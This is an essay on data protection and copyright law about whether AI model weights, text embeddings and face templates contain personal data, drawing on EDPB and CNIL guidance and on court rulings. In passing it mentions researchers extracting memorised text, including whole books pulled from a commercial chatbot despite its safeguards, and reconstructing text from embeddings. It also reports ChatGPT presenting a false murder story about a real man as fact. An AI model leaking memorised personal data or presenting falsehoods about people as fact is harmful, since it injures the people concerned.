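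The authority also responded to researchers who had extracted personal details from models. It argued that a match could be a coincidence, and that a successful attack takes expertise, time and a copy of the training data to check the output against. It said this could require disproportionate effort and might be a crime under German law. One research team had reported spending only $200 on queries, but the authority replied that this left out the researchers' time and the work of comparing the results with nine terabytes of text.

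The argument from tokens would also exclude ordinary text files that are personal data. A text file containing "Mia Müller hat gelogen" stores only codes for single characters, none of which relates to her, yet the file is plainly personal data if somebody can tell which Mia Müller it means. The test is what software can get out of the whole file. The authority replied that a model generates new text, whereas a file returns its contents, and that no key restores the training data in the way a key restores an encrypted message.

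The weights of Llama 3.1 70B are too small to hold most of its training data word for word. The 70 billion weights take up about 140 gigabytes at two bytes each. Meta trained the model on some 15 trillion tokens, or roughly 60 terabytes of text, which is over 400 times as much, and no lossless compression method comes close to that ratio. But the weights do hold some of the text word for word. Cooper and colleagues got the model to write out nearly all of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* by prompting it with the book's first few words.

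The "Mü" and "ller" example also oversimplifies how a language model works, because the model calculates each token from everything that comes before it, often thousands of tokens. A high probability for "ller" after "Mü" alone is a fact about the German language, but a high probability for "0142" after "Dora's new number is 555" is a fact about Dora.

The point about effort is better, but it confuses proving that a model memorised something with using what it memorised. A researcher needs the training data to prove it, but a stranger who gets Dora's number from the model can simply dial it. The authority could have put more weight on how rarely such attacks succeed when the prompt doesn't give the answer away, as in the tests by Luo and colleagues. That low success rate is a good reason to doubt that a given model holds data about a given person, but it doesn't support a rule that no model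 holds data about anyone.

Hamburg's view did not become the common one, even within Germany. A year later, the federal data protection authority, BfDI (2025), opened a public consultation and stated that large language models can reproduce personal information from their training data verbatim.

### The Board's test

The Irish regulator asked the Board in September 2024 whether a model trained on personal data is ever personal data itself. The Board gave most of its answer in *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), adopted on 17 December. The opinion is addressed to national regulators, who are supposed to take "utmost account" of it when they investigate.

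A model designed to provide information about people in its training data is never anonymous. The Board's example is a speech generator fine-tuned on one person's recordings to mimic that person's voice.

For all other models, the Board asked whether personal data remains "absorbed" in the weights. A model counts as anonymous only if there is an insignificant likelihood that anyone could extract personal data about people in the training set directly from the weights, or obtain it through queries, on purpose or by accident. Regulators judge this by the GDPR's usual test of reasonably likely means, and must consider people who were never supposed to have the model. The Board also answered the point about "relating to", without mentioning Hamburg. It said information can relate to a person even when its encoding hides the connection, as long as software can recover it.

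The likelihood of extracting personal data from the model has to be insignificant "for any data subject", so a low average is a poor defence. If the training text names 100 million people and the average chance of extracting a person's details is one in a million, an attacker who tried everyone would expect to succeed with about 100 of them.

How closely a regulator should examine a model depends on who can access it. Anyone can attack a freely downloadable model with any method for as long as they like, whereas only employees can query one that a company keeps in-house. The law firm VISCHER had gone further in *Language models with and without personal data* (2024), arguing that whether a model is personal data has to be judged from the position of the people who write the prompts and see the output. On that view, the same weights could be personal data for the operator of a public chatbot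 and not for a factory that uses them to sort invoices. The ruling in EDPS v SRB, which came after the Board's opinion, gives this some support, because the Court of Justice accepted that data can be personal for one holder and not for another.

### What a developer has to show

Under the GDPR a company must be able to demonstrate that it complies, so a developer who claims a model is anonymous has to produce the evidence. The Board said regulators can look at how the developer chose its sources and whether it filtered out personal data it didn't need. They can ask whether it used training methods that limit what a model learns from any single record, such as differential privacy, which adds a measured amount of noise during training. They can also ask for code reviews, the ratio of training data to weights, and reports on who attacked the model, how, and with what result.

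If a regulator cannot confirm the claim from these documents, it can treat that as a breach in itself. Passing the tests doesn't prove the claim, because resisting one attack is not evidence that a model would resist others.

France's regulator turned the Board's test into a flowchart (CNIL, 2025). A developer first looks for signs of memorisation, which CNIL's *Analysing the status of an AI model with regard to the GDPR* (2026) details. They include names or exact birth dates in the training data, duplicates, records of unusual people, many weights relative to the amount of data, and published attacks on similar models. A single sign may be enough to require attack tests. In one CNIL example, a model predicts lung cancer from patients' locations, habits and medical histories. Few of the patients live in certain areas, so somebody with access to the model's scores might be able to work out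 whether one of them has cancer.

The CNIL recommends starting with the easiest attacks. In its example, a hospital takes a model trained on public web text and fine-tunes it on patients' reports with the names removed. Simple prompts extract personal data that came from the web text. The hospital can then either assume that the reports are just as easy to extract and protect the model accordingly, or try harder attacks to find out whether the reports can be extracted too. Under the CNIL's flowchart, a model is "presumed" anonymous if no reasonable attack extracts personal data.

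A company can also leave the model unchanged and build protections around it, which the CNIL calls encapsulation. Users cannot access the weights, the system limits who can query it and how, and filters change the output. If attack tests then show that the likelihood of extraction is insignificant, using the system may fall outside the GDPR even though the model itself remains covered. This brings the French approach closer to California's AB 1008, which covers systems capable of outputting personal information. Encapsulation relies heavily on the filters, and researchers have extracted whole books from a commercial chatbot despite its safeguards, so a developer should need very good test results before claiming that use of its system falls outside the GDPR.

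Some claims of anonymity will turn out to be wrong because someone invents a better attack. The CNIL then expects the developer to treat any extraction of personal data as a possible data breach, and to report it within 72 hours if it puts people at risk. The developer is not necessarily at fault if its analysis was sound at the time, but the regulator may still require it to retrain or withdraw the model.

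### False statements about real people

Most complaints that have reached regulators concern false output, which neither the Hamburg paper nor the Board's opinion was mainly about. IAPP's *Alleged AI chatbot hallucination becomes basis of GDPR complaint* (2024) reports that the privacy group noyb filed an early one with the Austrian authority in April 2024 because ChatGPT had given the wrong birthday for the group's founder. According to noyb, OpenAI had offered to block answers about him but said it could not correct the date.

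A worse case followed in March 2025. When Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian, asked ChatGPT about himself, it produced a false story that he had killed two of his sons and gone to prison for 21 years, according to the BBC's *Man files complaint after ChatGPT said he killed his children*. Irish Legal News' *GDPR complaint after ChatGPT accuses man of murdering children* reports that the story included the correct number and sex of his children and his home town. On his behalf, noyb complained to the Norwegian authority that OpenAI had broken the GDPR's rule that personal data must be accurate. By October 2026 the case was with Ireland's regulator, according to Jansen's *When AI hallucinates facts about individuals*.

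Jansen thinks that whether an invented statement about an identifiable person is personal data depends on whether it comes across as fact or fiction. If a user asks for a crime story with Holmen as the villain, nobody should read the result as information about him. But ChatGPT presented its story about Holmen as biography. The GDPR's right to correction would be pointless if false information could not be personal data. The Board also wrote that data extracted from a model may be inaccurate because the model inferred it statistically.

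So Holmen probably has a claim about the output under either view, since Hamburg accepted that people can demand correction of what a chatbot outputs. A claim about the weights is much harder to make. The model may have memorised his home town, but it presumably never trained on a text about the murders, because there were no murders. Retraining would not help if the training data contains nothing to correct. OpenAI could train the model to decline questions about private individuals, or block his name, but neither would remove a falsehood from the weights, because the falsehood arose when the model generated the answer.

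### Training on public posts

Courts have said more about the data used to train a model than about whether the model itself is personal data. In May 2025 a German consumer association asked the Higher Regional Court in Cologne to stop Meta from training AI on the public Facebook and Instagram posts of adult users. The court refused, finding provisionally that Meta had a legitimate interest in the training and no equally effective alternative that intruded less on users. It gave weight to the posts already being public, to Meta's removal of identifiers such as names and email addresses, and to users' ability to object. A court in Schleswig rejected a similar request that August because the Dutch foundation behind it had waited too long to seek an urgent order.

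Those safeguards are incomplete. Ana's objection keeps her own posts out of the training data, but not what Ben posts about her. Removing Dora's name from a post does little to protect her if the next line mentions her street and job. The Cologne judges decided only whether the training could go ahead, and lawful training can still leave personal data in the weights.

Lawmakers may make such training easier to justify. In September 2026 noyb published a leaked draft from Ireland, which was chairing the member states' talks on the Digital Omnibus. In *AI*, noyb, which is campaigning against the plan, describes it as a general presumption that using personal data "in the context of AI" is lawful. Even a rule that broad would not by itself take away people's rights to see and correct their data, so whether the weights contain personal data would still matter.

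### Song lyrics in Munich, photographs in London

Two copyright judgments, issued a week apart in November 2025, are the closest courts have come to ruling on what model weights contain. They seem to contradict each other, though less than the headlines suggested.

In *GEMA v OpenAI*, the German society that collects royalties for songwriters sued over the lyrics of nine well-known German songs, which ChatGPT had output largely word for word in response to simple prompts. OpenAI argued that its models store no particular training data and only reflect what they learned from all of it, and that users are responsible for what their prompts produce. The Munich Regional Court rejected both arguments. It found that the lyrics were too long and complex to match by chance, so the models must have memorised them. Because copyright law gives authors control over reproduction in any form, the court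 held that it made no difference that the text existed only as probabilities spread over the weights. Germany's exception for text and data mining didn't help OpenAI, because it covers copies made to analyse a text, not a lasting copy inside the model.

*Getty Images v Stability AI* concerned Stable Diffusion, an image generator that Stability had trained partly on Getty's photographs. The training took place outside the UK, and Getty dropped its claim about it during the trial. Its remaining copyright claim relied on a rule against importing or dealing in an "infringing copy" of a work. Justice Joanna Smith of the English High Court agreed with Getty that something intangible, such as a set of weights, could be an infringing copy. But she held that Stable Diffusion's weights were not an infringing copy because they were not a copy. Training had changed the weights, but they had never stored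 the photographs.

The facts explain much of the difference. GEMA got the model to output its lyrics. Getty argued that a model is an infringing copy if making it involved copying, not that the weights held its photographs. So Smith never had to consider a model that had memorised a particular picture. Image generators sometimes memorise pictures, and on her reasoning a model that stored one might well be an infringing copy of it.

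The legal questions differed as well. The Munich judges asked whether fixing lyrics in the weights was an act of reproduction under a right that EU law defines very broadly. Smith was interpreting a British statute's definition of an infringing copy, which Parliament wrote with imported goods in mind.

OpenAI said it disagreed with the Munich ruling, which was open to appeal. In London, Smith gave Getty permission in December 2025 to take the question of infringing copies to the Court of Appeal.

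A. Feder Cooper and James Grimmelmann had argued for something close to the Munich result in *The Files are in the Computer* (2024). Under US law, a copy is a physical object that contains a work in a form people can perceive or reproduce, directly or with a machine. They reason that if somebody can get a near-exact copy of a large part of a work out of a model, the model contains that part. A short prompt doesn't contain the text of a novel, so the text must come from the weights. They conclude that the copying happened during training and that the output only reveals it.

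Cooper and Grimmelmann argue that a pattern in a model can be detailed enough to be the work itself, much as a compressed music file is a set of numbers from which a player rebuilds the song. This is their answer to the usual objection that a model contains only patterns. They limit the claim to what a model has memorised, so a model isn't a copy of everything it trained on. In their view, whether the copy is legal depends on other parts of copyright law, such as fair use.

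This weakens the technical half of Hamburg's argument. If the weights can hold a song, Hamburg cannot show that they hold no personal data just by pointing out that they consist of relations between tokens. The legal half survives in principle, because data must relate to a person to be personal, whereas lyrics can be protected without relating to anyone. But it is hard to see how a memorised phone number next to Dora's name would not relate to her.

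Memorization is harder to prove for personal data than for song lyrics, because a model can produce a correct birth date by chance but not a page of lyrics. But copyright protects wording, so a paraphrase may not infringe, whereas Dora's address is personal data however the chatbot phrases it.

### What each answer means for people and for companies

| | If the weights hold no personal data (Hamburg) | If the model is not anonymous (the Board and the CNIL) |
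|---|---|---|
| Access | Covers prompts, answers and databases | Also covers what the model has memorised |
| Correction | Correct the chatbot's answers | Retrain the model, or filter the answers if retraining is disproportionate |
| Deletion | Delete stored prompts, answers and training data | Also applies to the weights, within limits |
| Unlawful training | Doesn't affect another company's use of the model | The other company has to check, and a regulator can order the model deleted |
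| Keeping a downloaded model | Outside the GDPR | Needs a legal basis |

Suppose Dora writes to the developer of a model that isn't anonymous. CNIL's *Ensuring and facilitating the exercise of data subjects’ rights* (2026) recommends that the developer have a set of prompts ready to check whether the model has memorised something about a person, and ask the person for prompts that seem to bring the data out. If the developer finds her number, it should give her examples of the output. If it finds nothing but can't rule out memorisation, it should tell her so.

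The developer can also reply that it cannot identify her in the model. Graßhoff, Hansen and colleagues (2026), in *Models in the dark*, warn that this could become a dangerous loophole if regulators read it broadly. Their concern is reasonable, because the less a developer tests, the more easily it can say that it found nobody. The CNIL's advice to let people supply their own prompts partly addresses this problem, but only for people who have already seen their data in the model's output.

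The right to deletion does not guarantee retraining either. The CNIL weighs the cost against the sensitivity of the data and the harm it could do. A developer may in principle refuse a public figure's request to be removed from a large model that gives correct information about public functions. If a model for insurers reveals the settlement of somebody's claim, the company should normally find a solution. It can handle several requests in one retraining and filter the output in the meantime, but it must respond to each within a month, or three if the work is complex. Graßhoff and colleagues report that some scholars believe the GDPR entitles people to a full retraining.

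A filter that blocks a list of people who have objected could reveal who is on the list through gaps in the answers, so the CNIL prefers general rules, such as masking all phone numbers. Retraining and unlearning carry a similar risk. Graßhoff and colleagues note that somebody who can query a model before and after a deletion may be able to work out what the company deleted.

For a chatbot on a company's own servers, the two answers may therefore lead to much the same result. Under Hamburg's view the company has to deal with the false or private output, and under the Board's view filtering that output will often be enough. The results differ once the weights leave the company's servers, because the filter does not go with them.

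If a dentist downloads an open model that has memorised Dora's number and runs it on the practice's computer, Hamburg's view is that storing the file has no significance in data protection law, although the authority still recommended safeguards against extraction. Under the Board's view, the dentist is processing Dora's data. The dentist should have made some effort to find out whether the developer trained the model lawfully, and cannot ignore a regulator's finding that it did not. How much effort depends on the risk, which is presumably small if the model only drafts appointment reminders. If the developer trained the model unlawfully but then made it anonymous, the Board would let the dentist use it freely. The FTC was stricter with Everalbum, which had to delete its models regardless of what they contained.

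Suppose Dora persuades the developer to remove her number. If the developer gave the model to a few known customers, Article 19 of the GDPR requires it to tell them unless this is impossible or takes disproportionate effort, and the CNIL expects it to send them the new version. If the developer published the weights, Article 17(2) requires it only to take reasonable steps to inform others who hold the data. Graßhoff and colleagues point out that the GDPR imposes this duty for deletion but not for correction. They also cite Meta's figure of more than a billion downloads of its Llama models, which makes it nearly impossible to reach everybody.

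Many of those who downloaded a model will have changed it. The CNIL's *Un outil pour explorer la généalogie des modèles d’IA en source ouverte*, which introduces a tool for tracing how open models descend from one another, describes the usual ways. People train a model further on their own data, round its weights to make it smaller, attach a small add-on that adapts it to modest hardware, or merge it with another model by averaging some of their weights. Each new model may still contain Dora's number, and nobody can tell without testing it. The CNIL built the tool to study how people could exercise their rights under these conditions. It can help to show which published models descend from the one that held her number, but it can't trace the copy on the dentist's computer, which was never published.

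## Five legal tests applied to the same representations

Whether the dentist who downloaded the model owes Dora anything depends on what the judge considers first. The dentist holds Dora's phone number if the judge starts with what someone could extract from the model, but if the judge starts with how the dentist uses it, the dentist is drafting appointment reminders, which doesn't involve her.

Courts, regulators and legislatures have used five such tests. Judge Donato applied an origin test, looking at how Facebook had made its numbers, because BIPA covers a "scan of face geometry". The FTC took a similar approach when it made Everalbum delete every model it had trained on users' pictures. In *Zellmer* the Ninth Circuit applied an identification test and found that Facebook's signatures could not identify anyone. The GDPR's ban on processing biometric data and the Texas exemption for AI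 both depend on use, and the Samsung ruling depended on control. The EDPB's opinion on AI models, California's AB 1008 and the Munich judgment on song lyrics all depend on extraction, meaning what someone can get out of the numbers.

The table applies the five tests to six objects. "Held" marks a court ruling, and "undecided" marks a question that a court left to a jury or a later case. The other cells are inferences from the experiments and from the wording of the laws.

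| | Origin | Identification | Use | Control | Extraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face signature, deleted after comparison | Undecided: Facebook's users settled before a jury could say whether it scans face geometry | Held: cannot identify, on the evidence in *Zellmer* | Naming people in photographs | Meta, for a fraction of a second. Undecided: whether that is collecting | Age and sex, and probably a likeness, until deletion |
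| 128-number faceprint on a phone | Undecided: for a jury in the Apple case | Undecided: for the same jury | Grouping photographs by person | Held: not Samsung, for similar templates. Undecided: Apple | Some traits, and probably a likeness |
| Image hash | Held: no face scan, on the complaint in *Martell* | Held: cannot identify, on the same complaint | Finding copies of known pictures | The platform, or whoever keeps the list | A blurred thumbnail |
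| Embedding of a medical note | A text about a patient | Yes, if the note names the patient and the holder can query the embedding model | Searching records | The hospital, and perhaps its hosting company | Often the name, sometimes the whole text |
| Activation feature for a named person | A pattern in a model's response to many texts | Only with a label that gives the name | Studying or steering the model | Whoever has the weights and the feature | Roughly whether the model recognises the name |
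| Weights that recite a private person's birth date | Training on text that contained the date | Yes, for anyone who puts the name in a prompt | Answering all kinds of questions | The developer, and everybody with a copy | The date. Held, for song lyrics: the weights contain them |

Courts have answered five of the thirty questions. For the image hash and Samsung's templates, the judges relied on the plaintiffs' allegations, before anyone had to produce evidence about the software. The Munich ruling concerned copyright.

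### Where the tests disagree

Meta computed Zellmer's face signature from his face for a feature that names people, so the origin and use tests both favour protecting it. The Ninth Circuit's identification test does not protect it, and that result is defensible only because Meta had nothing of his to compare it with.

A faceprint on a phone may meet a test based on identification but fail one based on control. The software can pick Dora out of Ana's photo library, but under the Samsung ruling the manufacturer may not hold the faceprint, and Ana is unlikely to send her friends a written notice before photographing them. That would leave Dora with nobody she can realistically hold responsible for a working template of her face.

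An image hash creates almost no risk of recognition, because it cannot be used to find a person in a new photograph. But if someone reports an intimate picture of herself to have it suppressed, a thief who steals the list of hashes and inverts hers gets a blurred version of the picture. The identification test covers only recognition, so a judge who applies it will miss the harm of disclosure.

A hospital embeds its notes to search them, so a test based on use would probably not cover the embeddings. An inversion model can still recover most of the patients' names from the embeddings of short extracts. The hospital's hosting company might argue that the embeddings are anonymous in its hands because it never saw the notes. Under the EDPB's draft guidelines on anonymisation, that argument fails where the company processes the data on the hospital's behalf, because regulators then judge the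 data from the hospital's position. An independent research institute that received the same embeddings for its own work could be judged from its own position.

The activation feature is the most unusual item in the table, because a researcher wrote a name beside a pattern in the model without measuring the person. The GDPR protects only living people, so it does not cover a feature for Richard Feynman, who died in 1988. In EU law, information can relate to a person through its content, purpose or effect. A note that a model recognises a living singer's name contains little information about her. But if the company turns the feature down so that its chatbot will not discuss her, it is using the feature to treat her differently from other people. That makes the argument that the feature is personal data much stronger.

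Weights that recite Ana's birth date clearly meet the extraction test. The control test covers too many people, because the developer controls the original and everyone who downloaded a copy controls that copy, including people who have never heard of Ana. None of them would fail the FTC's origin test, provided the developer got the page with her birthday honestly.

### Classifications that expire

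A company knows how it made a file, what it uses the file for and who controls it, and it knows when it changes any of these. But whether the file can identify a person, and what someone could extract from it, depend partly on people outside the company.

How safe a face template appears depends first on the decoder used to test it. An engineer who tested ArcFace templates with the 2017 inverter might have called them fairly safe. By 2024 a better method had made that assessment false, although the stored templates had not changed.

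The comparison set matters just as much, and it need not involve faces. Netflix published more than 100 million film ratings by almost 500,000 customers after removing the names and slightly altering the ratings. *Opinion 05/2014 on Anonymisation Techniques* (2014), from the EDPB's predecessor, the Article 29 Working Party, reports that researchers could pick out 99% of the customers' records using eight ratings with dates accurate to within two weeks. With two ratings and dates accurate to three days, they could pick out 68%. Most readers would have seen only a list of numbers, but a colleague who remembered a few conversations about films could have identified a customer.

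Research can also remove an unrecognized protection. Until a 2025 method for aligning two sets of embeddings, most people who stole a file of text embeddings could not exploit it unless they knew which model had made it.

Purtova (2018), in *The law of everything*, points out that data can be anonymous when a company collects it and become personal later while "just sitting there". Under the EDPB's draft, too, data becomes personal again if the chance of identification stops being insignificant, and the holder must answer for what it does with the data from then on. This works for a file on the holder's own server, but it does not address copies the holder sold or published while it had no duty to keep track of them.

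Court rulings also become outdated as the technology changes. The Ninth Circuit limited its finding to the evidence before it, but later judges cite the holding without mentioning the state of the art in 2024. Lawyers deciding whether to take a new case will look at how the last one ended.

Templates classified as personal data can also lose that status. If a company deletes the only copy of its face network, its old templates become much harder to use, and deleting the names stored with them makes them even harder to use.

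### The case for rough categories

One reply is that legislatures have never needed this kind of precision. A driver who does 50 in a 30 zone breaks the law even on an empty road, and no court hears evidence about the chance of a collision. Similarly, BIPA lists fingerprints without an exception for smudged prints. Such a rule tells a company what to do before it acts, which matters under a statute that requires consent before collection. A company deciding in 2026 whether to ask for consent can't take into account an inverter that will be published in 2028.

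Rough categories also spare judges from having to work out how software represents faces, which they do badly, as the rulings on Facebook's software showed. The FTC resolved its case against Everalbum without any theory of what the company's network contained.

This reply seems right for face templates. "Numbers that software computes from a face in order to tell people apart" would have been a good category in 2008 and still is. It does not depend on what the entries mean, whether anybody can rebuild the face, or how large the gallery is. It would cover some harmless templates, such as Zellmer's signature if Meta really did delete it at once, but a legislature could exempt numbers that nobody keeps.

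The reply is much weaker for representations whose content varies widely. "Text embeddings" covers both hospital notes and recipes, and "model weights" covers both a chatbot that recites Ana's birthday and a weather model that has never processed a name. Any single rule for such a category will be badly wrong about a large part of it. Hamburg's position that language models hold no personal data was a rule of this kind. It was clear and easy to apply, but wrong about every model that has memorised somebody's details.

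Applying the law doesn't require an explanation of how a network works internally when the company's purpose in computing the representations establishes what they can be used for. Otherwise, someone has to test them to find out.

### Fixed lists

The most conservative reform is to update the lists of biometric identifiers. Illinois could add "face embedding" to BIPA's list and end a decade of argument about what counts as face geometry. The FTC's Everalbum order already defines the term to cover any data derived from an image of a face.

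That definition is both too broad and too narrow. It covers the landmark positions used by a virtual try-on tool, which cannot identify anyone, and with $1,000 per person at stake, class actions against such tools would follow. It excludes the hospital's embeddings, even though they are linked to patients' names. A list drawn up this year will also omit whatever engineers start storing next year, as the 2008 list omitted embeddings.

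In *Data Is What Data Does* (2024), the American privacy scholar Daniel Solove makes a more basic objection to lists. He argues that the sensitive categories many laws specially protect, such as health, ethnicity and biometric data, are arbitrary, and that many have borders too blurry to use. Ordinary data can also easily stand in for sensitive data. If the law protects only what is on the list, companies can infer sensitive traits from unlisted data. If it also protects any data from which somebody could infer a listed trait, nearly everything qualifies. For example, a classifier can read apparent ancestry from a face template, whatever the company meant to store.

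### Measured thresholds

The 2014 opinion sets out three risks to test data against, rather than a list of data types. The risks are singling out, linkability and inference. Singling out means isolating the records that identify one person, linkability means connecting two records about the same person or group, and inference means deducing an attribute with significant probability from other attributes. The opinion considers a technique robust if it prevents all three.

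A shop's list of nameless face templates meets none of the opinion's criteria for anonymity. Ana's template (0.8, 0.6, 0) is unique to her. Its similarity score with her next photograph is 0.96, so the shop can link the two, and a classifier can predict her sex from the template. Under the opinion, if a company kept its detailed original records, a copy without the names also remained personal data for everyone who received it.

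The EDPB's draft of July 2026 keeps the three risks under new names (No Record Isolation, No Linkage and No Inference) but drops that strictness. According to *Anonymous to whom*, an analysis by the law firm Slaughter and May, the most significant change is that anonymity now depends on who holds the data. Data that passes all three tests is anonymous, while data that fails one needs further analysis. This is sensible, because every face template is unique and so is every random-looking share of a split iris code. *Anonymisation After SRB*, a commentary on the draft, warns against treating "singling out" as a "magic word" that ends the discussion. The harder question is whether the holder could use a unique record to treat somebody differently.

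The draft's most useful addition is to count only inferences that are specific and meaningful. A specific inference concerns an identifiable person. A meaningful one could affect that person, relies on the data and goes beyond general knowledge. One can infer from "green is a popular colour" that Connor likes green, but that does not make the statement Connor's personal data. In harder cases, the draft suggests producing the data with and without the person's records and checking whether the inference can still be drawn.

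Memorisation researchers would like to make this comparison for language models, by training one model with a page about Ana and another without it. If only the first can give her birth date, it relied on her data, but if both can, the page was unnecessary. Few companies will pay for a second training run for each person, but the draft also lets a developer argue that general knowledge would have been enough.

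These tests are hard to turn into a number. Under the EDPB's draft, a technique can succeed even if it works against only one person in a large dataset, which leaves little room for percentages. The number would also depend on how hard the attacker tried, and a company choosing its own tester would have an incentive to pick one who tried less hard.

In one of the draft's examples, somebody uses a company's data to estimate every employee's salary, gets only one right with any confidence, and can't tell which one. The draft does not count this as a successful inference, so it matters whether an attacker can check a guess. Guesses are easier to check against embeddings than against weights. An attacker who reconstructs a medical note from a stolen embedding can embed the reconstruction and compare the two embeddings. If they are practically identical, the text is almost certainly right. A stranger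 who gets a birth date out of a chatbot has no such check, although getting the same date repeatedly is a clue. On this reasoning, a leaked file of embeddings deserves more suspicion than a leaked model from which an attacker can recover the same share of facts.

A company that does not want to assess each possible attacker can use the draft's "simplified approach", which ignores differences between holders and errs mostly by treating anonymous data as personal. Those planning to publish embeddings should probably use it, since anyone could hold the data after publication. The EDPB also expects AI agents to reduce the time and cost of re-identification, which would make test results go out of date sooner, and it recommends safety margins and periodic reassessment. The consultation on the draft closed on 30 October 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *Schrodinger's data* (2026).

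### Rules about harm and inference

Solove would make a company's duties proportionate to the harm and risk of collecting, using and sharing data, whatever type of data it is. A company could then have light duties when it uses a set of 512 numbers in a family photo album and heavy ones when it uses the same numbers in a tool for finding protesters. This approach fits the evidence better than any list of data types, because the experiments show that the risk depends heavily on who has the numbers and what else they have.

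A rule about harm would be harder on plaintiffs, though. It might have left Facebook's users with nothing, since the three lead plaintiffs testified that they had suffered no real harm. Solove also counts risk, which would help plaintiffs because a stored template creates a risk before anybody misuses it. But to estimate the risk of a stolen template, a regulator has to know what a thief could recover from it, and the evidence for that comes from the inversion experiments, whose results go out of date.

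In *A Right to Reasonable Inferences*, Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt of the Oxford Internet Institute propose regulating the conclusions that companies draw about people. They call inferences "economy class" personal data because people have weaker rights to see, correct and delete what a company has deduced about them than what they told it. The EU Court of Justice has contributed to these weaker rights by repeatedly declining to use data protection law to decide whether an assessment is correct, although it held in 2017 that an exam candidate's answers and the examiner's comments are the candidate's personal data.

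The proposed right covers high-risk inferences, meaning those that invade privacy or damage a reputation, and those that cannot be verified but are used in important decisions. Before drawing such an inference, a company would have to explain why the source data is an acceptable basis for it, why the inference is relevant to the decision, and whether the method is accurate. The person could challenge the inference afterwards, though the company would not have to revise it. A shop that wanted to use face templates to record customers' sex would have to disclose how often its classifier is wrong.

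Wachter and Mittelstadt expect trade secrets law to be an obstacle to a right to reasonable inferences, because it may protect both the models and their outputs. The right assumes that a company knows what it has inferred, which may not be true with neural networks. A network that ranks loan applicants may represent their ethnicity in its activations without ever outputting it, and the company could honestly report no inference about ethnicity. The right also does not protect people against a thief, who would not comply with a duty to justify inferences.

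### Purtova's warning

All of these proposals leave open how much information the law should cover. Purtova worries that the European definition of personal data is expanding to cover everything. Most critics of the definition concentrate on identification, but Purtova puts as much weight on the words "relating to". Because information can relate to somebody through its purpose or effect, even weather readings become personal data once a company uses them to assess or influence people. A law with duties as heavy as the GDPR's cannot work if it applies to nearly all information. Companies would buy certificates to look compliant, and regulators would enforce the rules selectively.

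Purtova doesn't want a narrower definition for now, partly because of advertising billboards that estimate a passer-by's age, sex and mood and pick an advert to match, but can't recognise the person again. In 2017 Ireland's regulator took the view that such billboards do not record, match or store personally identifiable data. Purtova thinks choosing an advert for one passer-by already singles that person out, and the EDPB's draft supports that reading. The numbers inside the billboard might last a tenth of a second, like Meta's face signatures.

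For the longer term, Purtova sets out three options. Legislators could narrow the definition of personal data, but a database owner who cannot identify anyone now may be able to after buying a little more data. They could keep the definition and reduce the duties where the risk is lower. Or they could stop distinguishing personal data from other data and require at least an assessment of likely effects before any automated processing. That would be consistent, but it would apply even to routine processing such as a bakery's flour orders.

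*Exploring the Tenability of the GDPR Becoming the 'Law of Everything'* (2023) replies that the concept of personal data is broad but not limitless. The EDPB's example about Connor and the colour green illustrates one limit, since an inference from general knowledge does not turn its source into personal data. Wachter and Mittelstadt instead reply that a law of everything is less alarming when it gives people so little control over the inferences that affect them most.

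Europe's governments want to keep the definition of personal data, as the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announces. White reports that their position also includes an amendment on standards for pseudonymised data, meaning data with the names replaced by codes. If the definition stays broad, lighter duties for lower risks look like the most practical of Purtova's options. Purtova objects that somebody still has to decide where the heavy duties begin. A file of face templates could start with light duties and become subject to heavy ones when a researcher elsewhere publishes a better method of reconstructing faces from templates.
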